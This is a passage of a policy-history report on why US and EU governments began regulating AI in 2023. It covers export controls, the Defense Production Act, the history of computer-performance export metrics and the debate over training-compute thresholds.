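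The controls should therefore not count as an early policy on catastrophic AI risk, but their timing is useful evidence. Both the controls and the AI research that inspired them came before ChatGPT, so neither the public excitement nor a new statute can explain why the government acted in October 2022. It acted because a few well-placed officials were convinced that computing power mattered and persuaded their superiors. Yglesias's column about ASML appeared nine days before the American announcement, but people in the White House had been working on the subject since the previous year. The Netherlands and Japan later added their own restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

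### What officials believed about long-term risk

If officials had the means to act on AI, they may have left catastrophic risk unaddressed because they did not think it was urgent. The best early evidence is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the last months of the Obama administration. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government.

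Its technology committee described a feared scenario in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines are far more intelligent than people, who then lose control of their future or become extinct. But the committee agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that AI with human-level general ability was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy".

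The committee also argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified, and this argument did not depend on the date. It saw the best preparation for extreme risks as dealing with the security, privacy and safety problems AI was already causing, and funding research on the longer-term ones. Someone who accepts this argument has no reason to look for a special tool against catastrophic risk, even if several are available.

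The committee recommended monitoring progress toward General AI. It said a group of officials should track technical milestones and report to senior members of the administration, and the government should watch progress in other countries. Companies should keep the government informed about their own progress, including whether they expected to reach any milestones soon. The committee also noted that competition might make commercial labs more secretive and monitoring more difficult. In 2016 it already saw why the government would want this information, but it asked companies to volunteer it. Seven years later, Biden's order made some of this reporting compulsory.

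President Obama held similar views. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by a research institute that works on risks from advanced AI, quotes his interview with *Wired* that autumn, in which he said that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He thought it somewhat prudent to watch for benchmarks that would show general intelligence approaching. The World Economic Forum (2016) cited his remark in the same interview that most people were worried about losing their jobs to a machine, not about the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence far exceeds our own.

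These statements show that senior officials had heard of catastrophic risk and gave reasons for setting it aside, none of which was a lack of legal power. But officials who think a danger is decades away are unlikely to investigate whether they have the legal power to address it, so their silence about that power proves little. The statements also come from an earlier administration, and Buchanan's group took AI more seriously five years later. Even so, the public case for the 2022 controls was about China's armed forces and police, and the belief that AI was important influenced policy well before concern that it might be catastrophic did.

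### Tools aimed at foreign rivals

A defender of the lack-of-levers explanation can reply that all this evidence concerns the wrong problem. Fischer and colleagues considered six goals the government might have: getting AI for its own defence agencies, strengthening domestic industry, getting better information about research, and denying each of these three to a rival. They did not include making American models safer. They came closest to it when they suggested further research on other tools, such as standards for testing and evaluating AI.

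The October 2022 controls have the same limitation, since they did not restrict American labs. More than two years later, with Biden's executive order still in force, Buchanan told the CSIS audience that the government had "very little control" over what companies released in the United States.

Export controls apply inside the United States to some extent. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so a control on some type of model could have affected who was allowed to work on it. The October 2022 rule also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. But in each case the government's authority depends on a foreign person or destination, so it can't use these rules to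 stop an American team from releasing a dangerous model to American customers.

The objection is much less persuasive for the Defense Production Act. Congress has gradually widened the Act's definition of "national defense", which now includes preparing for natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other national emergencies. The government used the Act for a non-military emergency during the Covid-19 pandemic. Congress had last renewed it in 2019, so Biden did not need a new law to apply it to American AI developers in 2023. A president who was worried about their models in 2021 could have tried the same thing.

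The military purposes of the older tools also overlap with the concerns of 2023. In the 2018 review, officials looked for technologies that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction, and under the Biden order they asked developers for their models' results on tests related to biological weapons. Officials had long regarded such weapons as a national security danger, and by 2023 they also thought an American chatbot might contribute to that danger.

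The objection rules out most of the inventory as tools for domestic safety, including the export controls, investment restrictions and visa rules that the government was most willing to use. It leaves the Defense Production Act, which could support a demand for information but had not been tried on AI models. Anyone drafting such a demand in 2021 would have had no agreed way to say which models were dangerous. Officials writing the chip controls did not have this problem, because they could identify the hardware they wanted to restrict by its technical specifications.

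## The case that existing powers lacked a way to measure AI

A third explanation, the measurement explanation, is that the statutes were old but officials could not have used them well. According to this explanation, nobody could say until some point between 2020 and 2023 which models a rule should cover or what a safety test should look for.

Officials needed a way to identify powerful models, and they could use training compute once research on scaling laws had tied it to performance. They also needed dangerous-capability evaluations so that the test results companies reported would cover important risks.

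### The 2021 proposal to monitor AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* argued in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, that governments knew too little about AI to govern it. Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at Cambridge, and Jack Clark, who worked at Anthropic, wrote the paper. They pointed out that officials used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic data to plan roads, but had nothing similar for AI. When officials wanted to know about the technology, they convened experts, which was slow and haphazard.

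Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to build their own capacity to measure AI, which means collecting information that reduces uncertainty, and to monitor it, which means repeating those measurements over time to catch changes. NIST had already provided an example of such measurement in 2019, when it tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that many worked less well for some demographic groups than for others. Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments run such tests continuously and create new ones where researchers had none.

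They also came close to proposing the compute-based trigger that governments adopted in 2023. They observed that a language model's potential for benefit and harm grows with the computing power used to develop it. Governments that monitored where companies were using large amounts of compute might therefore learn early who was about to build a highly capable system. One of their suggested pilot projects was to track who controlled the talent, data and computing power behind AI, so that policymakers would know whom to regulate.

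The proposal otherwise differed greatly from the policies of 2023. Most of its examples concern biased or unreliable systems, and it contains no test of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Whittlestone and Clark also wanted governments to examine products that any customer could buy, without access to company secrets, whereas Biden's order required companies to report on training runs they were still planning.

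The proposal relied on public information, so it needed a budget and some staff but hardly any legal power. This suggests that the measurements were missing less because of a scientific obstacle than because governments had chosen not to fund them. Whittlestone and Clark made the same point about facial recognition and synthetic media, where officials could have followed progress for years before the products spread.

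They predicted that if governments ignored the advice, companies would release systems that surprised policymakers, leading to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". The EU's late choice of a compute threshold fits this prediction fairly well, since the highest figure its negotiators considered was 100,000 times the lowest.

### What governments still could not measure

Governments acted on AI in 2023 before the science they relied on was ready. Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compared American, European and Chinese rules with the state of AI research and found that many of the rules depended on techniques that were immature or did not exist. Both the EU and the United States required developers to notify the government about very large models, but neither had a way to check whether someone was training one. Researchers had suggested chips that count or limit their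 own computations, but until such chips exist, regulators mostly have to trust what developers report.

Testing had similar gaps. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Reuel and colleagues cite a 2023 review that found no evaluations for a wide range of risks, and they add that the existing ones might not measure what they were meant to. They also wanted more technical experts inside government to turn broad aims into specific rules and enforce them.

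These gaps have been slow to close. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes expertise and staffing in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce". However, Britain's institute managed to hire from DeepMind and other leading labs, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. In August 2026, *The Closing Window* said work on modelling AI threats was at an early stage and warned that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

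Governments acted in 2023 without reliable tests, and may still lack them, which counts against the measurement explanation. Parts of Biden's order also called for information that companies could have provided in 2021 without any tests, such as who possessed their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protected the weights from theft.

Officials needed to know which companies to ask. A compute threshold can identify them, but so can a list of names, such as the seven companies that made the July 2023 commitments. The case that existing powers lacked a way to measure AI is more convincing for stricter rules. A government that wanted to forbid the release of dangerous models would need a good test of danger, and companies could fairly object to a ban based on a poor one.

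### Kingdon's model of policy change

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon offered an account of policy change that helps separate missing measurements from missing political will. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, three streams of activity run through government more or less independently. In the problem stream, issues compete for officials' attention. In the policy stream, specialists inside and outside government develop ideas. The political stream contains the national mood, pressure from interest groups and changes in who holds office. People can join the three streams only while a policy window is open, and Kingdon called those who do so policy entrepreneurs.

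The model allows for a solution to exist before officials notice the problem. Most opportunities to change policy pass unused, and Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that specialists may have to prepare a solution before anyone wants it, because attention often moves elsewhere before there is time to design one.

A solution must also meet the usual criteria, which Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis list in *From policy theory to application*: technical feasibility, fit with prevailing values, tolerable cost and appeal to decision-makers. Under the lack-of-levers explanation, the policy stream had no usable proposals in 2022, whereas under the measurement explanation it had proposals that were not technically feasible.

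The other two streams changed quickly in 2023. A timeline from The Republic of Agora (2024) includes three events from May: the heads of leading AI companies met President Biden, Sam Altman of OpenAI testified before Congress, and, on 30 May, leading developers and academics signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Three weeks later Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, announced a framework for AI policy, and he spent the summer and autumn organising briefings for senators, as the Washington Examiner's *Rise of the chatbot* reports.

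Policy solutions were only partly ready in 2023. Whittlestone and Clark had proposed a monitoring plan two years earlier, but *Advanced AI Governance* found more organised work on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that the policy window opened before the most harmful capabilities had appeared, so advocates had to seek rules for dangers nobody could yet demonstrate. Warnings about AI-designed pathogens left some decision-makers more alarmed than the evidence justified, and the advocates lost credibility when later findings suggested the current risk was limited. Leicht thinks they should have focused on building safety institutes, which could develop expertise before the next window.

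Under Kingdon's model, therefore, the measurement explanation accounts for less of the timing of 2023 than its supporters might like. Attention and political interest changed enormously within six months of ChatGPT's release, while the technical means of testing models improved more gradually. Whittlestone herself later put more weight on politics. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, she describes how policymakers' interest rose and then fell between the British safety summit of November 2023 and the Paris summit of early 2025. She still recommends better government monitoring, but also advises specialists to draft regulations that are politically impossible now, so that the drafts are ready when interest returns.

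### What federal documents discussed before ChatGPT

Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, used Kingdon's model to study 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the federal government had collected as its key AI strategy papers. He labelled more than 4,100 paragraphs across about 2,300 pages by the problems, solutions and events they mentioned. He wanted to know whether officials treated AI mainly as a matter of economic growth and international competition, or gave equal weight to its social and ethical effects.

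Officials mentioned ethics almost everywhere but rarely made it their main concern. Ethics came up in 57 documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the dominant theme in 40 and ethics in only 12. Nearly 96 per cent of the events officials cited involved matters such as technical advances and military competition, rather than scandals, accidents or protests. The problem they raised most often was how to realise AI's benefits. Four kinds of solution made up 53 per cent of the total: cooperation, research and adoption, access to data, and training for workers.

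Schiff suggests several reasons why ethical concerns seldom became specific policies. Some proposals went beyond what American policymakers would accept, and others did not fit any one agency's remit. He also points to technical feasibility, quoting an August 2019 document in which NIST reported broad agreement that AI standards should reflect ethical considerations, but said it was "not clear how that should be done" or whether the science was sufficient. This is good evidence for the measurement explanation because it comes from the government's measurement agency and predates ChatGPT.

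The study gives at least as much support to a simpler explanation, that officials barely discussed the most extreme risks and so had no occasion to discover that they couldn't measure them. Artificial general intelligence came up fewer than 63 times, less than once per document on average, so Schiff left it out of his main analysis. Public warnings from figures such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk hardly appeared. Schiff did all the labelling himself and looked almost entirely at the executive branch, but neither limitation seems likely to have hidden an active official debate about catastrophe.

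A companion study, *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024), compared nearly 4.9 million public Twitter messages about AI with 1,477 from members of Congress between 2017 and 2019. Public attention to AI tended to come before congressional attention, but this pattern did not hold for public discussion of ethics. Schiff cautions that the findings are not firm proof of causation. If the general pattern held in 2023, the public's sudden interest in chatbots would have drawn politicians to the subject regardless of the state of AI testing.

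### Adding rules and redirecting them

Officials often change an old policy tool, a case that the choice between new and old leaves out. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) distinguishes four ways rules and institutions change. The table lists examples from the paper beside the closest cases from AI policy.

| Type of change | What happens | Mahoney and Thelen's example | Nearest case in AI policy |
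|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace old ones | Markets gradually overtaking state control in China and Cuba | None of the main measures of 2023 |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones | Vouchers added to an existing school system | Duties for general-purpose models added to the EU's AI bill |
| Drift | Rules stay the same while circumstances alter their effect | Japanese electoral districts left unchanged as people moved to cities | British reliance on existing regulators as general-purpose models spread |
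| Conversion | People turn an old rule or body to a new purpose | The YMCA's move from religious to community work | The Defense Production Act used to question AI developers |

The EU example fits this argument only loosely, because the AI Act was still a bill when negotiators added to it. National Journal (2023) notes that early versions did not mention general-purpose systems. The British example fits better. In 2022 the government told existing regulators to oversee AI with a light touch at the point of use, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, and ChatGPT's arrival raised fears that this would not be enough.

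Mahoney and Thelen expect conversion where opponents have little power to block a change and the existing rule leaves room for interpretation. Both were true of Biden's order. Opponents can block a bill in Congress at many stages, but a president needs no vote to apply an existing statute to a new industry. The Defense Production Act also defines national defense broadly. The order involved some layering too, since it attached a new definition of covered models to the old power to ask questions.

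Their theory explains the form of the American policy much better than its timing, since the Act was just as flexible in 2021. Something else must explain the two-year delay, possibly the lack of measurements.

### Evidence that could settle it

If the measurement explanation is right, governments should have combined old authority with new triggers and tests, and made little use of authority or tests alone. The American record partly fits. Biden's order combined a 1950 statute with a new compute threshold. The 2018 review of emerging technologies had authority but no clear trigger, and it produced almost nothing on AI. Officials restricted advanced chips, which they could describe precisely, a year before they required reports on models. But they were also more worried about China than about American labs, which could explain why the chip restrictions came first.

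Testing without authority has had more effect than the explanation suggests. Whittlestone and Clark recount that Gender Shades, a 2018 academic project, found that commercial facial recognition systems worked unevenly across gender and skin type, and that IBM responded by updating its system. Britain's safety institute has tested frontier models for years without any power to compel their developers.

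Critics can also object that the explanation fits any outcome, since its supporters can always attribute action to good enough measurements and inaction to a missing one. Kingdon's model attracts the same complaint. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, calls the model's flexible concepts both the reason for its popularity and a weakness. Herweg and colleagues recommend studying policy windows that opened without producing any change, as well as those that produced it.

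Supporters can avoid the objection only by naming the missing part and saying when it arrived. If they name a trigger, their explanation fails if officials had ignored a usable one for years. OpenAI published an analysis of the computation behind leading AI systems in 2018, and by August 2021 Whittlestone and Clark had recommended that governments monitor large uses of compute. Biden signed his order 26 months later. Supporters can answer that the 2021 proposal contained no numerical threshold, so their case depends largely on when someone first suggested one that could have been written into a rule.

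An earlier compulsory survey of AI developers would damage the measurement explanation even more, because it would show that officials could question the industry without a threshold. Internal records from 2021 and 2022 would also help. If a memo showed that officials rejected a reporting order because nobody could define the models it should cover, that would strongly support the measurement explanation. If it showed that they dropped the idea because no senior official was interested, that would refute the explanation for reporting duties.

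## How far compute thresholds came from export controls

American officials had been setting numerical limits on computers for about half a century when President Biden signed his AI order in October 2023. Nearly all the earlier limits were on speed, because export controls govern which machines may go abroad, and officials can work out a machine's speed before it ships. Biden's order included one limit of this kind, for computing clusters, and its wording closely follows export law. The order's limit for models, a total of 10²⁶ operations, came from AI research. If officials lacked a way to measure AI before 2023, it was this count of total operations.

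### Measuring computers from the Cold War to 2006

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom. Computers were hard to control because, as *High-Performance Computing* explains, leading-edge technology became ordinary within a few years. Officials also wanted a single number that could rank machines of very different designs, and they several times changed how they calculated it.

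| Measure | Period | Simplified formula | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing data rate | About 1970 to 1991 | Bits in an instruction and the number it works on ÷ time taken | 100 million bits per second for some sales to China |
| Composite theoretical performance | 1991 to 2006 | Operations of several kinds per second, adjusted for the length of the numbers | 1,500 million operations per second for a "supercomputer" from 1994 |
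| Adjusted peak performance | From 2006 | 64-bit operations per second × 0.9 or 0.3, depending on the design | 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second |
| Chip score | From October 2022 | Trillions of operations per second × bits per operation | 4,800 |

Vivian Lawrence of NIST reviewed the oldest of these measures for the Commerce Department in *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (1989). She described the measure as "essentially a bit processing rate" and found that it did not suit computers with several processors. When the processors shared a main memory, officials counted the fastest one in full and added 75 per cent of each of the others, but they scored processors with separate memories individually.

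Lawrence gave an example of where this could lead, based on the rules for China, which the government later revised. A computer could have a rate of up to 100 million bits per second if its memory was no more than 134.5 million bits, or up to 155 million if its memory was no more than 72 million bits. A machine with sixteen processors, each with a rate of 88 million and its own memory of 8 million bits, passed the test. A machine with two of the same processors sharing a memory of 80 million bits had a rate of 88 + 0.75 × 88 = 154 million. It failed because its rate was above 100 million and its memory was above 72 million bits. An American company could therefore have sold China the sixteen-processor machine but not the much weaker two-processor one.

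The government's replacement, composite theoretical performance, was measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Gordon Bell, chief scientist at the computer maker Stardent, ridiculed the proposal in a 1991 magazine column, *If you like pointless exercises*. He objected that no machine could reach the speed the formula implied, and that fast logical operations on 16-bit data could earn the same score as the 64-bit arithmetic that scientific work needs. Bell wanted officials to use one or two of the standard test programs computer makers already ran, and to ask the industry for a limit that would change over time. His company sold computers, so he had an interest in looser rules. But the choice he described, between theoretical speed and tested performance, is much the same as the later one between compute thresholds and tests of what an AI model can do.

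The government kept raising its limits as computers improved. The Bureau of Export Administration (1994), as BIS was then called, redefined a supercomputer as a machine of at least 1,500 MTOPS, up from 195. By December 2000, companies needed a licence to sell computers above 28,000 MTOPS to countries of concern. GAO, Congress's auditor, concluded in *Export Controls* that the system was ineffective, because a buyer could exceed the limit by linking many uncontrolled machines into a cluster. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the president announced in January 2002 that the limit for countries such as China, India and Russia would rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, almost seven times the December 2000 level.

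By 2006 officials had given up on MTOPS altogether. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) explained that the formula was difficult to calculate and overstated the scientific power of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two, because it counted operations on short numbers. Officials most wanted to control vector supercomputers, which perform the same calculation on long rows of numbers at once. They introduced adjusted peak performance (APP), which adds up the speed of each processor after multiplying it by a weight:

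APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Here R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit or larger floating-point additions and multiplications, and W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. Officials chose these weights to reflect how much of its theoretical speed each kind of processor achieved in practice.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) gives the example of an AMD processor that performs 5.2 billion such operations per second, or 0.0052 trillion. An ordinary server with four of them scores 0.3 × 0.0052 × 4 = 0.00624. A cluster of any number of these servers on a common network such as Ethernet gets the same score, because the formula counts only one server. A Cray supercomputer with 1,024 processors of the same speed scores about 1.6, more than twice the limit of 0.75, because Cray links them with its own specialised network.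 Officials had in effect stopped trying to control the clusters that worried the auditors, which China was already building from parts anyone could buy.

The 2006 formula was also nearly useless for AI. It gives a score of zero to any processor that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic, however fast, but developers now train models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

### The chip test of October 2022

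The October 2022 export controls, which the government justified mainly by China's military use of AI and supercomputers, introduced a test for individual chips. Under the rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), an exporter multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. A chip meets the test's first condition if the result is 4,800 or more.

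Nvidia's A100, a chip that many AI companies used at the time, can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the same figure in its examples. The chip's score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4 per cent above the limit of 4,800. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with shorter numbers. In the rule's own example, 300 trillion operations at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both score 4,800.

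The new score was closer to the processing data rate of the 1970s than to the formula of 2006, since it roughly measures how many bits a chip handles each second. Officials had removed operations on short numbers in 2006 because these distorted the ranking of scientific computers, but restored them in 2022 because AI developers depend on them. They also kept some of the earlier wording, so under both rules exporters are to calculate the highest speed theoretically possible and rely on what the manufacturer claims "in a manual or brochure".

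The rule's other condition was that the chip could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than ordinary memory. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so a chip with slow links is less useful to them. Before 2006, officials had rejected proposals to measure connections, partly because the terms were hard to define.

The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by making a chip that failed one of them. The A100's links run at 600 gigabytes per second, exactly at the limit. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same arithmetic speed but links of 400 gigabytes per second. BIS dropped the data-transfer condition after a year, in October 2023, and added a test of performance density, which divides a chip's score by its area. The rule now covered, among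 others, chips with a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92. Export Compliance Daily quotes the bureau's explanation that chips below the 2022 limits "were still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

### The speed and the total in Biden's order

The 2022 rule, as quoted by the accounting firm KPMG, also introduced a definition of a supercomputer as a system with a "collective maximum theoretical compute capacity" of at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflops in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. A year later, Biden's order, as published in the Federal Register, covered a set of machines in a single data centre with a "theoretical maximum computing capacity" of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The machines also had to be on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second.

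The order's cluster threshold appears to derive from the export rule. Both definitions set a minimum theoretical speed and require the machines to be close together, in nearly the same words. The order's drafters raised the speed a thousandfold, however, and had lower-precision arithmetic in mind. A company would have needed about 320,000 Nvidia A100 chips to reach the threshold with 16-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's later H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so 50,000 of them would have reached it.

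The order left out a useful part of the export test, the adjustment for the bit length of the numbers being processed. It also did not specify which length to use, so the same H100s would have counted for only about half as much if their owner calculated their speed with 16-bit arithmetic instead of 8-bit.

Unlike the speed threshold for clusters, the thresholds for models counted total operations, 10²⁶ in general and 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares such a total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. A cluster at the speed threshold needs eleven and a half days to reach 10²⁶ operations at full speed, but at 40 per cent of full speed it needs 10⁶ ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

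A cluster with a peak speed of 10¹⁹ operations per second, a tenth of the order's threshold for clusters, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 290 days at 40 per cent of that speed. A model trained this way would meet the order's threshold for models even though the cluster fell below the one for speed. Another company might own a cluster above 10²⁰ and use it only to answer customers' questions, without training any model that the order covered. An export official can classify an A100 by reading its specifications, but the chip would need about 10,000 years at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations.

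The order combined the two tests for foreign customers of American cloud companies. Until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition, a model counted as a potential cyber danger only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and ran on a cluster above the speed threshold.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls Biden's order "the first living example of a compute threshold". This is right for thresholds on total computation, which are the article's subject, but American law had included thresholds on computing speed for decades.

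### Where the training total came from

AI researchers began counting total operations to explain progress in their field. Training compute for notable models doubled roughly every two years until about 2010, in line with the improvement of computer chips. After that it doubled about every six months, which Heim and Koessler attribute largely to higher spending. A 2018 study using OpenAI's data estimated that this growth could continue for another 3.5 to 10 years. When researchers repeated the analysis with more data in 2022, they estimated 8 to 18 years.

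These trends showed that developers were using more compute, but an official would also need to know whether it made models more capable. Evidence for this came from scaling laws, which researchers usually state in terms of a model's loss, a measure of the errors in its predictions. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found in 2020 that a language model's loss fell roughly in proportion to C⁻⁰·⁰⁵, where C is training compute. Using ten times as much compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵ ≈ 0.89, a fall of about 11 per cent.

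Even a gradual improvement in loss, such as this 11 per cent fall, can come with a sudden gain in ability. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 could do almost no arithmetic, and that performance rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps appear only because tests mark each answer as either right or wrong. That scoring is appropriate for many dangers, since a nearly correct cyberattack does no damage.

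Developers can also estimate the total before they start training. Training the usual kind of language model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, so the total was about 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ × 3 × 10¹¹ ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations. OpenAI had published both figures by mid-2020, so in early 2021 an official who wanted a threshold above every known model could have done this calculation and put 10²⁴ in a draft rule.

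Few people seem to have proposed compute thresholds before 2023. Heim and Koessler found little academic work on them, and the four papers they cite as proposing them all date from 2023 or 2024. Their list may be incomplete, and in 2021 Whittlestone and Clark had recommended monitoring large uses of compute, though they didn't name a figure. Still, the dates give some support to the view that officials lacked a usable trigger before ChatGPT. The research behind such a trigger was available by 2020, but officials had no proposal to use it in a rule.

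### Why 10²⁶ and 10²⁵

Biden's order doesn't explain the choice of 10²⁶, and the best clue is how the figure compared with existing models. It was about five times the estimated compute used to train GPT-4. Some proposals called for a threshold above every system already in use and suggested 10²⁶ or 10²⁷. Heim and Koessler think this approach makes sense because models beyond the current frontier are the most likely to have new dangerous abilities. At 10²⁶, the order covered no existing model when Biden signed it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which mentions the order's revocation in January 2025, still lists no known model above that threshold.

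The EU's figure of 10²⁵ was low enough to include the leading models of 2023. The AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model above 10²⁵ has them. By July 2024, only Inflection-2 had been officially reported as above the threshold, but outside estimates also put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra above it.

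Both figures are round powers of ten, which suggests that officials chose them to select a group of companies and not because someone had calculated where danger begins. Jack Clark, the co-author of the 2021 monitoring proposal, worked out what the thresholds meant in money in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. He assumed that a developer rents H100s for $2 an hour each and gets 40 per cent of their theoretical speed:

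- One chip performs 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour.
- Reaching 10²⁶ takes 10²⁶ ÷ (2.88 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost about $69 million.
- Adding half as much again for faults and failed runs brings the cost to about $104 million.

Training a model at the European threshold would cost about $10.4 million. Clark thought very few American companies had spent $100 million on one training run, but that many companies, probably including France's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. California legislators later passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, but the governor vetoed it.

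### Export law takes up the training total

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS wrote a training-compute threshold into export law. Its AI Diffusion rule set worldwide conditions on sales of advanced chips and required licences to export the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless the developers had published the weights. The bureau already knew the figure well from drafting the reporting rules under Biden's order.

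Biden's October 2023 order took a speed threshold from export law. In January 2025, export officials issued a rule that took the order's threshold for total training compute and applied it to model weights. They had never before classified something by how much computing went into making it, but they needed the total because model weights are a file of numbers and have no speed. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply with most of it.

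### The argument over compute and risk

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good guide to risk, and warned that thresholds based on it might soon be obsolete. There is good evidence for both points. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result roughly every nine months. At that rate, the requirement falls tenfold in about 30 months (2^(30/9) ≈ 10). By the spring of 2026, a developer could therefore use 10²⁵ operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶ in late 2023.

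Improvements after the main training run make the compute total even less informative. Techniques such as fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on selected examples, can improve its abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The AI Act counts the compute used for these improvements. Heim and Koessler would leave it out, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 per cent as much compute as the main run. That argument has weakened since 2024 because developers have used far more compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

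A company can also keep a model's total training compute low without giving up much ability. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes how a developer might train a large model above 10²⁵ operations, never offer it in Europe, and use its outputs to train a smaller model below the threshold. Training one model across several data centres could similarly keep a developer below the speed threshold in Biden's order, because that threshold covered only machines in a single data centre. In 2000, Congress's auditors had made nearly the same complaint about computer clusters.

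Some dangerous models need very little compute. Researchers set MegaSyn, a drug-design tool, to look for toxic molecules instead of safe ones, and in under six hours it found tens of thousands that were potentially deadly. Biden set a lower threshold for biological models to deal with this, but Heim and Koessler are unsure that it made sense. Specialised biological tools typically need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and researchers know much less about how the abilities of these tools grow with scale. Inspectors might also find it hard to check whether a model's training data were mainly biological.

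Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a very crude measure of risk. Compute predicts loss, loss predicts ability, and ability predicts risk, but each prediction is imperfect and the errors accumulate. They reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. They think regulators should use it as a first filter to decide which models to examine more closely, and should base most safety requirements on what they find. Regulators in other fields already use such filters. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, imposes extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, though a large audience doesn't prove that a platform is harmful. Under the AI Act, a company whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that it poses no systemic risk.

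The main alternative to a compute threshold is to select models by testing their abilities, as Bell wanted to do with computers. Tests measure danger more directly, but developers can run most of them only after training, and they might train a model to get the score they want. Before training begins, developers know roughly how much compute they will use, and a cloud company could check the figure against its billing records without seeing the model.

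This reply works well for harmless models above the threshold, since a closer look can release them from further duties, but less well for dangerous models below it, which nobody examines closely. The AI Act partly covers that gap by letting the European Commission designate a model with equivalent abilities whatever its compute. Biden's order had no such procedure for individual models, although the Commerce Secretary could rewrite the technical conditions at any time. Export officials had less freedom, because a 1997 law required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the main limit on computer exports.

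Updating a training threshold is also harder than updating an export limit. The export limits on computers in the 1990s nearly always needed to go up, because faster machines became available everywhere. A limit on training compute might need to go down as algorithms improve, or up if models of a certain size prove safe. If regulators leave it alone, it will cover more models every year. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would have passed 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would have passed 10²⁶. For a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was only 14 to 16 additional models a year.

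Legislators have still kept fixed thresholds for training compute. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations. A California law in force since January 2026 uses 10²⁶ and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also uses 10²⁶. The federal government's voluntary scheme of June 2026 instead selects models by their capabilities.

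## Legal powers to compel AI companies

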